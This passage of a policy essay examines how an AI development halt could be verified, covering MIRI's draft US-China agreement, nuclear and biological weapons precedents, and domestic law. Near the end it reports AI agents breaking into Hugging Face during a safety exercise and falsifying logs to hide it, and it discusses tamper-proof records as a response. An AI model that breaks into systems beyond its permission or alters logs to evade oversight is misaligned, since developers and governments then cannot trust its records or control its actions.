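| Mutual inspection by two powers | Either power, within agreed limits | Each power for itself | Each power, by retaliating or leaving | Neither, unless it leaves |
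| A coalition led by the United States and China | Both leaders together | Both leaders together | Any member, though few could | Either leader |
| An international body | Its own officials or board | Its board | Members, on the board's advice | Depends on its voting rules |
| A jointly run AI project | Partners already have staff inside | The partners | Partners, by withholding keys or chips | Depends on its voting rules |

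### Voluntary openness and mutual inspection

An enforcer could open its data centres to foreign visitors without negotiating with anyone. This would be a quick way to start building confidence, and visitors might learn a great deal if they could go anywhere. But the enforcer could cancel the invitation without breaking any agreement, so the visits would be only weak evidence of what it will do later.

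Two powers can instead promise to inspect each other. Scher and colleagues note that each side was responsible for checking the other under the INF Treaty and the START treaties on long-range nuclear weapons. Inspectors made hundreds of visits in the first few years of START I. No higher body judged the results, so a government that suspected cheating could complain, retaliate or leave.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, are hopeful about verified agreements between rivals. They argue that a race to superintelligence would endanger even the winner, through war, loss of control of the system or the end of its own democracy. States that understood this would prefer mutual restraint and would race only if they expected others to. If that is right, an agreement would depend mainly on reliable inspections, and penalties could be modest. They also expect a superintelligence project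 to be easy to tell apart from civilian AI. That is more plausible for a huge new data centre than for a small team working inside an enforcement agency.

Mutual inspection depends on each side being able to withdraw something the other values. If a weak rival left in protest, it would lose its access to the enforcer's sites, and the enforcer might lose nothing.

### The draft agreement for a US-China coalition

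Scher and colleagues published MIRI's 15-article draft agreement in November 2025 and describe its numbers as best guesses for negotiators to revise.

An Executive Council governs the coalition. The United States and China are its first members, and it acts only by consensus. Below it, a Coalition Technical Body keeps the records, coordinates inspections and proposes changes to the technical rules. The Council appoints this body's director-general for four years and can remove them. In an emergency the director-general can tighten the limits on training, chips or research at once, but the change lapses after 30 days unless both leaders approve it.

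#### Training

The draft also limits further training of models that existed before the agreement to 10²³ FLOP. Between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP, the draft's threshold for a ban, by mid-2025, and anyone can download many of them. A treaty could not stop people from using those models, but it could stop large improvements to them.

A developer planning a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP must submit all its code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site then check that the run uses only methods on an agreed list, and both must approve it in writing. This is probably the draft's tightest restraint on the leaders, because an American laboratory would need a Chinese official's signature for even a medium-sized run, and vice versa.

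However, the technical body may allow runs above the upper limit for purposes it considers safe, such as medical technology, unless a Council member objects. The two leaders could use this exception to let themselves do work that worried everyone else, if the director-general they had appointed agreed.

#### Chips

Each member has 120 days to find every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s and move it to a declared site. It must also submit a register of the chips' locations, types, quantities and serial numbers. After that:

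- the member updates the register every 90 days;
- it gives 14 days' notice before moving any chips, and waits for approval;
- it counts broken chips as working until inspectors have overseen their destruction;
- it turns chips off if inspectors cannot establish what they are doing.

Monitoring also covers new chips, and the Council can limit how many the world makes each year so that no member stockpiles them for a quick restart. Both leaders must consent to any sale of chip-making equipment, even to another member, because a country could join, build its own chip industry and then leave.

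A state that planned to cheat could use the 120 days to hide chips. Scher and colleagues consider a schedule that would deal with sites with more than 100,000 chips in the first 10 days and those with more than 10,000 in the next 30. This would secure the largest sites sooner, but they warn that working in stages could give states more chances to hide smaller sites.

#### Research

Besides the AI research described earlier, the draft restricts the design of better AI chips, partly because a data centre with more efficient chips would use less electricity and be easier to hide. The technical body decides which restricted work is forbidden and which may continue under supervision.

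Under the agreement Scher and colleagues propose, every member would have to create or empower an agency that explains the rules to its researchers and punishes those who break them. The United States and China would interview researchers and provide auditors to work inside high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is manageable because the leading AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff in total.

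#### Inspections and enforcement

Any member can ask for a challenge inspection, a search of a suspected site at short notice. If the Council agrees, the host has to admit inspectors within 24 hours. Both the host and the requesting country have to approve the inspection team. No country has to accept more than 20 such inspections a year.

When one member accuses another of cheating, the accused has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the Council finds a violation, it can order extra monitoring, make the violator give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions. These range from cyberattacks to military strikes on AI hardware.

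A member with credible evidence can also take a Protective Action without asking the Council, which reviews it afterwards. The member has to publish its reasons, the targets and the conditions for ending the action. Other members promise not to retaliate against an action that meets the rules. So the legal right to punish is much wider than the right to order an inspection, although few countries would dare punish the United States or China.

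### Whether the leaders face the same checks

The draft sets the same limits for every member, but it does not give every member the same power to check them.

| Power | The United States or China | Any other member |
|---|---|---|
| Approve medium-sized training runs worldwide | Yes, through its inspectors | No |
| Block a challenge inspection of itself | Yes | No |
| Block a finding that it broke the agreement | Yes | No |
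| Receive everything the technical body knows | Yes | No |
| Block amendments | Yes | No, though it can recommend them |
| Take a Protective Action | Yes | Yes |

The draft has no rule requiring a Council member to step aside when it is under suspicion. Scher and colleagues justify giving the two leaders so much control by citing their geopolitical weight and the need for quick decisions, which are easier with fewer parties. Adding countries to the Council would give them a voice, but the consensus rule would also give each one a veto, making inspections easier to block.

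Negotiators could solve much of this by changing the voting rule. Scher and colleagues modelled their challenge inspections on those of the Chemical Weapons Convention but reversed the default. The convention's inspections go ahead unless three-quarters of its Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop them, and neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in that vote. The same rule would make inspection the default, as snapback did for sanctions on Iran, so neither leader alone could block a search of its own sites.

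Another weak point is that the draft allows more automated monitoring and less physical access for foreign inspectors at sites a member considers important to its national security. Scher and colleagues think this would make the agreement easier for governments to accept, but admit that it could hurt the agreement if members thought it unfair. An enforcer with a secret programme would very likely put it at such a site.

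These gaps matter less while the United States and China are about equally strong, because either could respond if the other blocked a search. If one state became dominant, though, the coalition would depend on that state's willingness to let others inspect it.

#### Countries outside the coalition

Members could also hide work abroad. In a post on countries that do not join, MIRI warns that members might secretly collaborate with these countries and move research to places nobody monitors. An enforcer might find a willing host especially easily, since many countries depend on it for protection.

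The draft therefore forbids members to fund, host, supervise or teach prohibited research anywhere in the world. The coalition would also try to reduce the number of countries where such research could be hidden, by offering countries that join the use of its computing clusters and banning imports of AI services from those that stay out. A government could still break the rule in secret, but if it did so in another country, officials there might also reveal the programme.

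### Nuclear inspectors and the strongest states

An international body with its own inspectors could search the enforcer's sites without waiting for another government to accuse it. The nearest existing model is the IAEA, which monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities, according to Scher and colleagues. Its 35-member board can vote to find a state in breach, and no member has a veto. But the board can impose few penalties itself and has to report the matter to the UN Security Council, where the five permanent members have vetoes.

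Those five are also the nuclear-weapon states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China. The treaty requires every other member to accept safeguards (the IAEA's inspections and accounting rules) on all its nuclear material in peaceful use. It does not require the five to accept any safeguards.

Instead, each of the five has made a voluntary offer, under which its government gives the IAEA a list of facilities and the agency chooses which to inspect. The American offer excludes anything with direct significance for national security, and the government can take a facility off the list. In practice the IAEA inspects only a few of the sites on offer, because its budget is limited and checking a power station in a country that may legally have nuclear weapons does little to prevent their spread.

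President Lyndon Johnson announced the American offer in December 1967, while governments were still negotiating the treaty. West Germany and other industrial countries had complained that inspections would burden their nuclear companies but not American ones. Johnson answered that complaint by offering to open American companies to similar inspections. He did not intend the offer to show that the United States had stopped making weapons, and it could not have done so.

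If an enforcer made a similar offer under a halt, it might list its commercial data centres and leave out its military and intelligence sites. Inspectors would then visit only the places least likely to contain a violation, and could truthfully report that they had found none.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty shows that an unequal agreement can attract almost every country. But its members knew which five states had the weapons and agreed that those states could keep them for the time being. An enforcer would claim to have no frontier programme at all, so exempting its sensitive sites from inspection would leave other states without any proof of the claim they most wanted to check.

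### The Baruch Plan

The United States proposed worldwide control of a dangerous technology once before, in 1946, when it was the only country with atomic bombs and had about nine of them. The proposal failed largely because the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on who should give up what first.

In March 1946 a group working for the State Department proposed that an international authority should own or control every dangerous stage of nuclear work, from uranium mines to processing plants. The financier Bernard Baruch, whom President Truman had chosen to present the plan, made it stricter. The main events were:

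1. On 14 June, Baruch presented the plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only after an effective system of control was working. Violators would face certain punishment, and no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to escape.
2. On 19 June, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed the reverse order. States would first ban the bomb and destroy all existing ones within three months of the ban taking effect, and work out controls afterwards. The Security Council veto would remain.
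3. On 1 July, while the talks continued, the United States tested an atomic bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific.
4. On 31 December, the commission approved the American approach by ten votes to none. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan then needed Soviet consent in the Security Council, which it never got.
5. On 29 August 1949, the Soviet Union tested its own bomb.

Each side had a reasonable objection to the other's order. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have had to let foreigners survey its uranium and inspect its industry while the United States still had the only atomic bombs. If the Americans had then found a reason to delay giving up those bombs, nobody could have forced them to do it. The Soviet Union was secretly building its own bomb, and under the Soviet plan the Americans would have destroyed theirs without any way of finding that out.

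The veto dispute was also about who would judge violations. Without a veto, a majority of the Security Council could have ordered punishment, and in 1946 most of its members were friendly to the United States. Removing the veto would therefore have constrained the Soviet Union much more than the United States, even though the rule was formally the same for both.

Perhaps no order of steps would have satisfied Stalin, who already had a large bomb programme under way, and Baruch showed little willingness to compromise. The case is therefore weak evidence that a better sequence would have produced an agreement, but better evidence of what a rival will ask for under a halt. The enforcer will want to keep its chips and enforcement AI until inspections work everywhere, and the rival will want to keep its sites closed until the enforcer gives up its lead. They could exchange smaller steps, with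 the enforcer dismantling an agreed number of chips each time the rival admitted inspectors to some of its sites.

### A jointly run AI project

The international authority proposed in 1946 would have run dangerous nuclear plants as well as inspecting them. Similarly, some AI proposals would place foreign staff inside a single permitted frontier laboratory, so the enforcer would have no exclusive programme for other countries to worry about.

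Scher and colleagues treat such a project as a possible way out of a halt, listing a cautious, globally monitored project among the conditions for lifting restrictions. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026), a machine-learning workshop paper published that July, assumes that everyone outside the project would remain restricted. Finke warns that the project would need perhaps unprecedented cooperation and could become powerful relative to any single member, so few governments might want to create it. If the project could not start without a particular state, that state could prolong the halt by refusing to join.

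During the halt, a smaller joint project could maintain the enforcement AI. The rival's engineers would then know what the models could do and see any attempt to improve them. But the country that hosted the computers might seize them. The State Department group foresaw this problem with nuclear plants in 1946 and suggested spreading them among countries, so that no government could gain a decisive lead by seizing the plants on its territory. Data centres could be spread out in the same way, but this would protect less well against theft because a model's weights, unlike a uranium plant, can be copied.

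### Domestic law as a restraint

An enforcer's own legislators and courts might see secrets that it would never show to a foreign inspector. If these bodies could stop a secret programme, domestic law might give a rival some reassurance. Patell and Guest examine three parts of American law that might restrain the use of powerful AI against other countries, and find large exceptions in each.

#### Special access programmes

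Special access programmes are the US Defense Department's security arrangements for its most sensitive technologies and operations. The department normally reports on them to Congress, but the Secretary of Defense can give a programme "waived" status, which restricts its details to the most senior members of the relevant committees and a few of their staff. A military AI programme that breached a halt could be given this status, and most members of Congress would not know about it.

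Patell and Guest suggest the department could rule out waived status for weapons derived from AI, or that Congress could forbid it. The department could also bring the official who oversees its policy on these programmes into talks with other governments. They warn that such a reform might have the opposite effect, because adversaries could take it as a sign that new AI weapons were coming.

#### Notice of covert action

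A covert action is an activity meant to influence conditions abroad while hiding the American role. By default, according to Patell and Guest, the president has to notify the intelligence committees of Congress within 48 hours of approving one and before it begins. They identify three exceptions:

- in extraordinary circumstances, the president can tell only eight congressional leaders, the "Gang of Eight";
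- the president can give no advance notice at all, and instead inform the committees "in a timely fashion" and explain the delay;
- after 180 days, the president can keep the information from the full committees by telling the eight leaders that extraordinary circumstances continue.

The law does not define "timely", and Congress and the White House have disagreed about what it means. Patell and Guest conclude that these exceptions could keep Congress uninformed indefinitely. They suggest setting a fixed deadline and abolishing the 180-day exception.

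The rules on covert action would cover the secret sabotage of a foreign data centre, but probably not a secret training run inside the United States, because the run would not be an attempt to influence conditions abroad.

#### War powers

The US Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, but presidents have often used limited force without asking it first. The War Powers Resolution requires them to report to Congress within 48 hours and stop within 60 days unless Congress approves. The executive branch has avoided these limits by defining "war" and "hostilities" narrowly. It said in 2011 that air strikes in Libya did not amount to "hostilities", and in 2018 that strikes in Syria were not war in the constitutional sense. It also did not seek approval for the 2025 strikes on Iran's nuclear programme, though some members of Congress thought it needed to.

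New laws could have similar gaps. A 2014 bill that Congress did not pass would have required consultation before a "significant armed conflict", defined as combat involving members of the armed forces and lasting more than a week. Patell and Guest point out that an attack by AI systems might involve no soldiers and end much sooner.

Stricter limits on war powers would also restrain the enforcer's legitimate work. If the enforcer had to wait for a vote before disabling a forbidden data centre, the site's owner might have time to finish a training run or move the chips.

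#### What a foreign government could observe

| Part of US law | What a rival could see | What it could not see |
|---|---|---|
| Special access programmes | The published rules and any change to them | Whether a waived programme exists |
| Notice of covert action | The statute and its exceptions | Whether the president has told anyone, unless someone leaks it |
| War powers | Debates, votes, some reports to Congress and usually the attack itself | Preparations, and any secret legal advice |

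War powers are the easiest for a rival to observe, but they concern open attacks, and waiting for one would be waiting too long. The rules on special access programmes are the most relevant to a secret programme, but the rival would see the least of how officials applied them.

Congress could do more with a law written for the halt. It could make it a crime for any official to fund frontier training, abolish secrecy exceptions for such work and protect staff who report it to foreign inspectors. A rival could read the law and watch how courts applied it. But the rival would still have to trust the legislators who received secret reports to act on them, even to their own government's disadvantage.

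A national law can also weaken the treaty it implements. Scher and colleagues cite the US law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention as a precedent for restricting private companies. The same law lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security, although the convention gives no right of refusal. If a government classified AI research by default, as the United States did with nuclear weapons research in 1946, the rules that kept private laboratories from sharing their work could also conceal research by the government's own scientists.

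A rival cannot assume that constitutional limits would survive a successful secret programme. Katzke and Futerman argue that whoever controlled a superintelligence would probably have too much power at home for democratic checks to work. Domestic law would therefore be most useful early on, while a few officials or judges could still stop the project.

### How long the promise lasts

Over several decades the enforcer will change governments many times, and new leaders may want different things, which is the type shift problem described earlier. They could also leave the agreement lawfully, as the United States has done with several important agreements.

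| Agreement | When the United States left | Its main stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 | 2002 | It needed defences against terrorists and hostile states |
| INF Treaty of 1987 | 2019 | Russia had broken the treaty |
| JCPOA of 2015 on Iran's nuclear programme | 2018 | The agreement was too weak |
| Paris Agreement of 2015 on climate change | 2020, and again after rejoining in 2021 | It was unfair to the American economy |

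The United States withdrew from the ABM and INF treaties even though the Senate had approved their ratification. An enforcer could easily adapt the reasons the United States gave for leaving. It might say that a hostile state was close to building dangerous AI, or that its rival had cheated, and support either claim with intelligence that nobody else could check.

Congress can make it harder for a president to leave a treaty. A 2023 law forbids the president to withdraw the United States from NATO without the consent of two-thirds of the Senate or a new act of Congress. A similar law for a halt would publicly signal commitment, but its legal force is less certain because the Supreme Court has avoided deciding whether a president can end a treaty alone.

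#### Notice periods and surrendered chips

The draft agreement has no end date. A member can leave if it judges that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk, which is the usual wording in arms control treaties. It must give 12 months' notice and, during that year, either send its large groups of chips and its chip-making equipment abroad to places the Council approves or disable them permanently. After it leaves, others may still take Protective Actions against it if they have credible evidence that it is pursuing superintelligence.

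These terms go well beyond those of earlier treaties. If the enforcer kept to them, it would gain little by leaving. But Scher and colleagues admit that enforcing them would be hard, citing North Korea, which withdrew from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. A departing enforcer would be much stronger than North Korea. As one remedy, Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States and China could install switches in each other's data centres, so that either could shut down the other's chips.

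Finke recommends a notice period of only four months, about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, and would let a member leave without giving up its hardware. The two proposals guard against different dangers. Finke assumes that a country outside the agreement might buy enough chips to catch up, and wants members to be able to respond before it does. If no outside country had a realistic chance of building frontier AI, Finke would not include a withdrawal clause.

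Four months' notice would give a rival little protection from a departing enforcer that kept its chips. Suppose the enforcer needed three more months after the notice expired to build a dangerous system. The rival would then have seven months to respond. Finke gives 12 months as the fastest planned construction time for a one-gigawatt data centre, so a rival starting from nothing would finish five months too late. With 12 months' notice, the rival would have three months left after construction to train its own system.

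Leaving out the withdrawal clause would not make the promise permanent either, because the omission would make leaving more embarrassing but would not physically prevent it. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state generally cannot leave a treaty that has no provision for withdrawal, unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. A state can also claim a fundamental change of circumstances as grounds for leaving. The United States has signed but never ratified the convention, though it accepts many of the rules as customary law.

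#### Who decides when the halt ends

Finke looked at major treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships and the environment, and found that none set out specific conditions under which it would end because it had achieved its purpose. A halt meant to be temporary needs such conditions. Good conditions would measure the danger accurately, be easy to verify, leave states some freedom and have worked before. Finke considers accuracy the most important and finds that progress in safety research and in society's preparedness would be the most accurate measure, but harder to verify than a fixed date.

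Finke recommends a five-year halt, during which a new organisation would propose the conditions for relaxing it. If governments cannot agree on the conditions by then, they can extend the halt by two years or let it end. Under this recommendation, a chosen group of states could decide for everyone.

A fixed term makes the halt easier for a new government to accept, because that government will soon have a say in whether to continue it. But Finke warns that developers who expected the halt to end would spend its last years preparing to restart. An enforcer could secretly do the same, and would need to hide its preparations only until a known date. If extending the halt required every government's consent, the enforcer could also end it by refusing.

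An enforcer might also want the halt to continue after it was no longer necessary, because no rival could catch up in AI while it lasted and the enforcer would keep its powers of surveillance and force. Finke notes that some actors might work to keep an agreement in place even after AI development had become safe, and that if the halt could end only after a period without AI accidents, someone could cause accidents to prolong it. A neutral panel could decide when to end the halt, although governments may be unwilling to let outsiders make that decision. If the enforcer could block the end, a rival would face permanent inferiority even if the enforcer had never cheated, which would give the rival another reason to start secret AI work.

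## Why rivals may disbelieve a state that has stopped

A state can renounce a weapon, destroy its stocks and sign a treaty, and its main rival may still believe it is lying. This happened with biological weapons, the closest precedent for an enforcer that has stopped but cannot convince its rival.

### The American renunciation of biological weapons

On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and limit its research to defence. In February 1970 he extended the decision to toxins, the poisons that living things produce. The army destroyed its stocks over the next few years, and the government gave cancer researchers part of the army's main biological laboratory, Fort Detrick in Maryland.

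The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. The United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom became its depositaries, the governments that keep its official documents. The convention bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where all three of those governments had vetoes.

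The Soviet Union expanded its own biological weapons programme at about the time it signed the 1972 convention banning such weapons. Much of the new work went to Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that claimed to make vaccines and other civilian products. The whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the Soviet government blamed infected meat. Western governments suspected a weapons accident but did not learn how large the programme was until Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989.

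#### What Soviet officials believed

Ken Alibek, the deputy head of Biopreparat, moved to the United States in 1992. In his 1999 memoir *Biohazard*, he writes that he and his colleagues did not believe Nixon's announcement. They knew that the Americans had ordered their weapons destroyed and laid off researchers, but they thought the American programme had become more secret.

Alibek wrote this years later, as a defector explaining his part in a forbidden programme, so his account needs support from other sources. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas interviewed other former participants for their 2012 history, *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. Fear of American cheating is only one possible reason for the expansion. Several participants describe how the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov persuaded Soviet leaders that genetics could produce new weapons, which also brought money to a neglected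 field of science. Russia has not opened the military archives that might settle the question.

The United States may itself have encouraged Soviet disbelief. Raymond Garthoff, a Cold War historian and former American diplomat, wrote in 2000 that American intelligence had used double agents to feed Moscow false reports of a secret biological weapons programme. Nobody outside the Russian archives knows how much these reports influenced Soviet decisions. An enforcer that had exaggerated its AI capabilities to frighten a rival could face the same difficulty, because the rival might still believe the exaggerations after the halt began.

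#### What the visits of 1991 changed

After Pasechnik's defection, the British and American governments put pressure on Moscow, and their experts visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991. In December, a Soviet delegation that included Alibek made a return visit to four American sites:

- Fort Detrick;
- the Dugway Proving Ground in Utah, a former test site;
- the Pine Bluff Arsenal in Arkansas, where the army had produced biological weapons;
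- a vaccine plant in Pennsylvania that the Salk Institute ran.

Alibek says that he expected to find signs of a weapons programme and came home convinced that there was none. He says that military officials wanted him to write in the report that the Americans still had an offensive programme, and that he refused. He left Biopreparat soon afterwards.

The Soviet Union broke up the same month, so the visits had no time to change its policy. The following year, Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the Soviet programme had existed and ordered an end to it. But his reasons included Western pressure and a collapsing budget, so it would be a mistake to credit the visits.

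This history is stronger evidence against delaying inspections than against inspections themselves. The Soviet Union could not inspect the American sites for 22 years. During that time it built up a large programme, which gave many officials a reason to keep believing in an American threat. When a visit took place, it quickly persuaded at least one senior official.

An AI halt would be harder to believe in one respect. Nixon's advisers doubted that biological weapons were of much military use to a country with nuclear weapons, so the United States lost fairly little by giving them up. The enforcer of an AI halt would be giving up a technology that its own leaders may have described as decisive. In November 2026 President Trump told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins", according to *Bessent* (Frudd 2026), a reposted Epoch Times report. SI, for "super intelligence", is his administration's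 term for AI. A rival would remember that remark if a later American government announced that it had stopped.

### A rival that cheats expects others to cheat

A government with a secret programme of its own has two reasons to suspect the enforcer. It may assume that other governments think as it does, and it knows from experience that a state can hide a programme.

The second reason, which is rational, is that a rival may have hidden its own laboratory from similar inspections and so trust them less. In an earlier example, five clean inspections reduced a rival's estimate of the chance of a secret programme from 30% to 12%, assuming that each had a 20% chance of finding one. If hiding its own laboratory led the rival to put that chance at only 5%, the same five inspections would reduce its estimate only to 25%. The enforcer would not know about the laboratory, so it would not understand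 why its evidence had so little effect.

Governments can also disbelieve a rival in good faith because they assume it shares their goals. Chinese companies have concentrated on using AI in factories and services, while the leading American companies aim for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which most people take to mean AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Carnegie Endowment, told the Los Angeles Times in May 2026 that many Americans are so sure of AGI's importance that they cannot believe China is not pursuing it, and wonder whether the focus on applications conceals a programme "hidden in the mountains somewhere".

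Most of the insiders the newspaper consulted think Beijing's guidance to its companies reflects its real aims. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the US State Department under President Biden, doubts that China lacks interest in AGI and thinks it has fallen behind because it is short of computing power. The public evidence fits a country that does not want AGI, one that wants it but lacks the chips, and perhaps one that is hiding a programme. An American official can therefore pick whichever explanation matches what the United States would do in China's place.

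The enforcer can do little about a suspicion that comes from the rival's own cheating, but it could start the halt by offering an amnesty to any state that declares a hidden programme within a fixed period. A rival that accepted would have less to hide, and both sides would learn how well such programmes had escaped detection. The offer might tempt some states to start a programme just to bargain it away, so it should cover only work that began before the negotiations.

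### When a clean inspection looks like good concealment

Alibek's colleagues mistook real disarmament for better secrecy. A suspicious government can treat any clean inspection the same way, reasoning that a competent cheat would make sure inspectors found nothing.

A rival is sometimes right to dismiss a clean inspection. If the enforcer chooses the sites and has months to prepare them, a cheating enforcer would pass as easily as an honest one, so the rival should not change its estimate. Perfect records can even be evidence of cheating, because large organisations usually have missing files and numbers that do not quite match. Suppose a cheating enforcer would present perfect records 95% of the time, because it had prepared them for inspectors, and an honest one only 50% of the time. By the updating rule described earlier, perfect records should then raise a rival's estimate of cheating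 from 30% to 45%.

An enforcer should therefore declare the gaps in its records. South Africa's nuclear records had gaps, and inspectors still accepted its overall account. An enforcer that admitted losing track of 3,000 chips, explained how, and let inspectors look for them might be more convincing than one whose register contained no errors.

If a rival treats a discovery as proof of cheating and a clean search as proof of clever cheating, its reasoning is unsound, because no inspection result could count in the enforcer's favour. To prevent this, both sides could agree beforehand which search results would lead the rival to consider cheating less likely. The rival would also choose the sites and dates, so that it could not later claim the enforcer had staged the result.

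This would not bind the rival's leaders, who could change their minds. But its inspectors and allies would know what it had agreed to, so the leaders would find it harder to win support for retaliation if they kept changing the standard.

### Officials who gain from reporting a threat

Soviet officials' careers, budgets and laboratories depended on belief in an American biological threat. If they had reported that no threat existed, their own government might have asked why it needed them. They may have sincerely believed in the threat, because people easily believe what justifies their work.

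A rival's intelligence service might have similar interests under a halt. It would get more money if the enforcer seemed to be cheating, and its officers would suffer more for missing a secret programme than for reporting one that did not exist. Former AI developers in the rival state might also welcome evidence that the enforcer was cheating, since it would be their best argument for reopening their laboratories.

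Leaders could allow for this bias if they knew how strong it was. Suppose an agency would always report a secret programme if one existed, and would report one 60% of the time if none did. Its warning should raise a leader's estimate of the chance that a programme exists from 30% to only 42%. A leader who wrongly believed that the false-alarm rate was 10% would arrive at 81% and might retaliate against an honest enforcer.

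Political interests also affect public statements. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent describes Chinese AI models as dangerous and argues that the best defence is for American laboratories to stay ahead, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Chinese models may well be a source of cyberattacks, but the claim also supports a policy that the administration favours for economic reasons, so a foreign government is likely to discount it. Foreign governments would respond the same way to an enforcer that justified its exemptions by citing threats only it could see.

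A second team can help if its budget does not depend on what it finds. The rival could ask scientists from several countries to examine the raw evidence separately from its intelligence service. Inspection rules could also give every member of a delegation the right to publish a dissenting opinion. Under such a rule, Alibek's conclusion could have reached other governments in 1992 even if his superiors had sent a different report. Publishing it might have put him in danger, however, so the rule would work best for inspectors who could move to another country.

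### Companies mistaken for the state

In the last of these exchanges over biological weapons, in 1994, Russian experts visited sites owned by the American drug company Pfizer, including a former Second World War weapons plant that the company had bought. The Americans saw Pfizer as a private business, but a Soviet-trained official had spent his career around supposedly civilian factories that the state had built for weapons, and would have seen little reason to believe that an American one was different.

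Rivals can also mistake an AI company's work for its government's, as the Chinese officers did when they took AlphaGo for an American state project. American officials and commentators make the same mistake about China. In April 2026, the White House accused Chinese actors of copying American AI systems on an industrial scale by training on their outputs, but the Los Angeles Times notes that it did not accuse Beijing of endorsing this in its memo. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) do not make this distinction in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, where they write that "China" uses access to American models to train its own and releases them in a way that hurts American companies.

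The assumption is sometimes right, because governments do direct companies. The same article reports that in June the US Commerce Department told the AI company Anthropic to treat its latest models as subject to export controls, and that Anthropic withdrew them from public release. An American reader may see this as regulation, but a Chinese official might take it as evidence that Washington can tell a laboratory to stop, and conclude that when a laboratory continues, Washington wants it to.

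An enforcer could weaken this suspicion by enforcing its laws where others could see. If it prosecuted a domestic company for breaking the halt, opened the case files and let the rival's lawyers watch the trial, the rival would have evidence that the state and the company had different interests. A cheating enforcer could stage a trial of an unimportant company, though it would lose more by doing that to a leading one. Records of contracts and payments between the government and AI companies would also be useful evidence, but they would not show instructions that an official gave in private.

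### What a government may not know about its own developers

The rival may accept that the enforcer's leaders are sincere and still doubt that they are right. American leaders, for example, were wrong about their own government after 1970. In 1975 a Senate committee revealed that CIA staff had kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin, in breach of Nixon's order. This was far too little for warfare, but it meant a presidential promise about toxins had been false for five years.

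AI adds a new version of this problem, because AI systems can do things their developers do not know about. In July 2026, nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise. An agent is an AI system that carries out a series of steps by itself. The agents tried to conceal their activity by falsifying logs, according to VOA, an American broadcaster. OpenAI's report dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its agents had probably done it.

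So the developer learned about the attack a week after it ended, when the victim had already announced it. A government that relied on the developer for information would have known no earlier. The agents were not training a new frontier model, and nothing suggests a company could overlook a training run that occupied 10,000 chips for days. But an agent that broke into another organisation's computers might run smaller AI experiments there, and its developer's records would not show them.

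The false logs matter more for a halt than the break-in does, because an enforcer would offer its computing records as evidence that it had stopped. A rival might now ask whether the enforcer's own systems had altered those records. The enforcement AI would be a particular worry, since its work could include breaking into networks and hiding its presence. Its records should go to a separate device that accepts new entries but does not let the AI change old ones.

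This leaves rivals with some suspicion however honest the enforcer is. Suppose a rival was certain that the enforcer's leaders had stopped but saw a 5% chance that some company, agency or AI system was carrying on without their knowledge. That chance would still exceed the 2% at which hidden work became worthwhile in the earlier example.

Faster self-reporting would reduce the risk and provide evidence. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that the United States and China would each need to require their major AI companies to report serious incidents before the two governments could warn each other. They would also have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to share. Under a halt, an enforcer that regularly reported its own minor breaches would show that its monitoring worked. If it reported none for ten years, a rival would have to guess whether none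 had happened, nobody had noticed them, or the government had hidden them.

### Fear that begins before the halt

Rivals may disbelieve the enforcer partly because of how it gained its position. In 2022 the AI researcher Andrew Critch criticised plans in which one organisation builds powerful AI and uses it to shut down everyone else's, perhaps by destroying their chips. He argued that supporters of this step, which they call a "pivotal act", overlook the years of preparation, when other laboratories and institutions would learn of the plan, or guess it, and become afraid.

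Critch was writing mainly about companies, but the argument applies at least as strongly to states. A government that planned to stop all foreign AI development would have to build up its own AI, map other countries' data centres and prepare ways to disable them, so it would look just like a government preparing to dominate the world. When it later announced that it had stopped too, its rivals would remember that it had been willing to act without their consent.

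Fear would also make the halt harder to verify. A state that expected someone to seize its chips would hide some beforehand. The enforcer might then find those chips and conclude that its rival had always meant to cheat.

One commenter replied that listing the problems with acting alone proves little without asking whether a unilateral or a multilateral plan would do more to prevent extinction. This commenter thought the unilateral plan had a far better chance of success, even after allowing for other people's reactions. Others doubted that governments would act together in time. They pointed out that the world had not banned research that makes viruses more dangerous, although that danger is easier to understand and much less money is at stake.

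The reply is right about the method. Suppose a unilateral plan would have a 20% chance of stopping dangerous AI if nobody reacted to it, and an agreement would have a 5% chance. Fear would have to cut the plan's chance by more than three-quarters before the agreement became the better choice. Nobody knows the real numbers, and the commenter gave no evidence for the large advantage they claimed.

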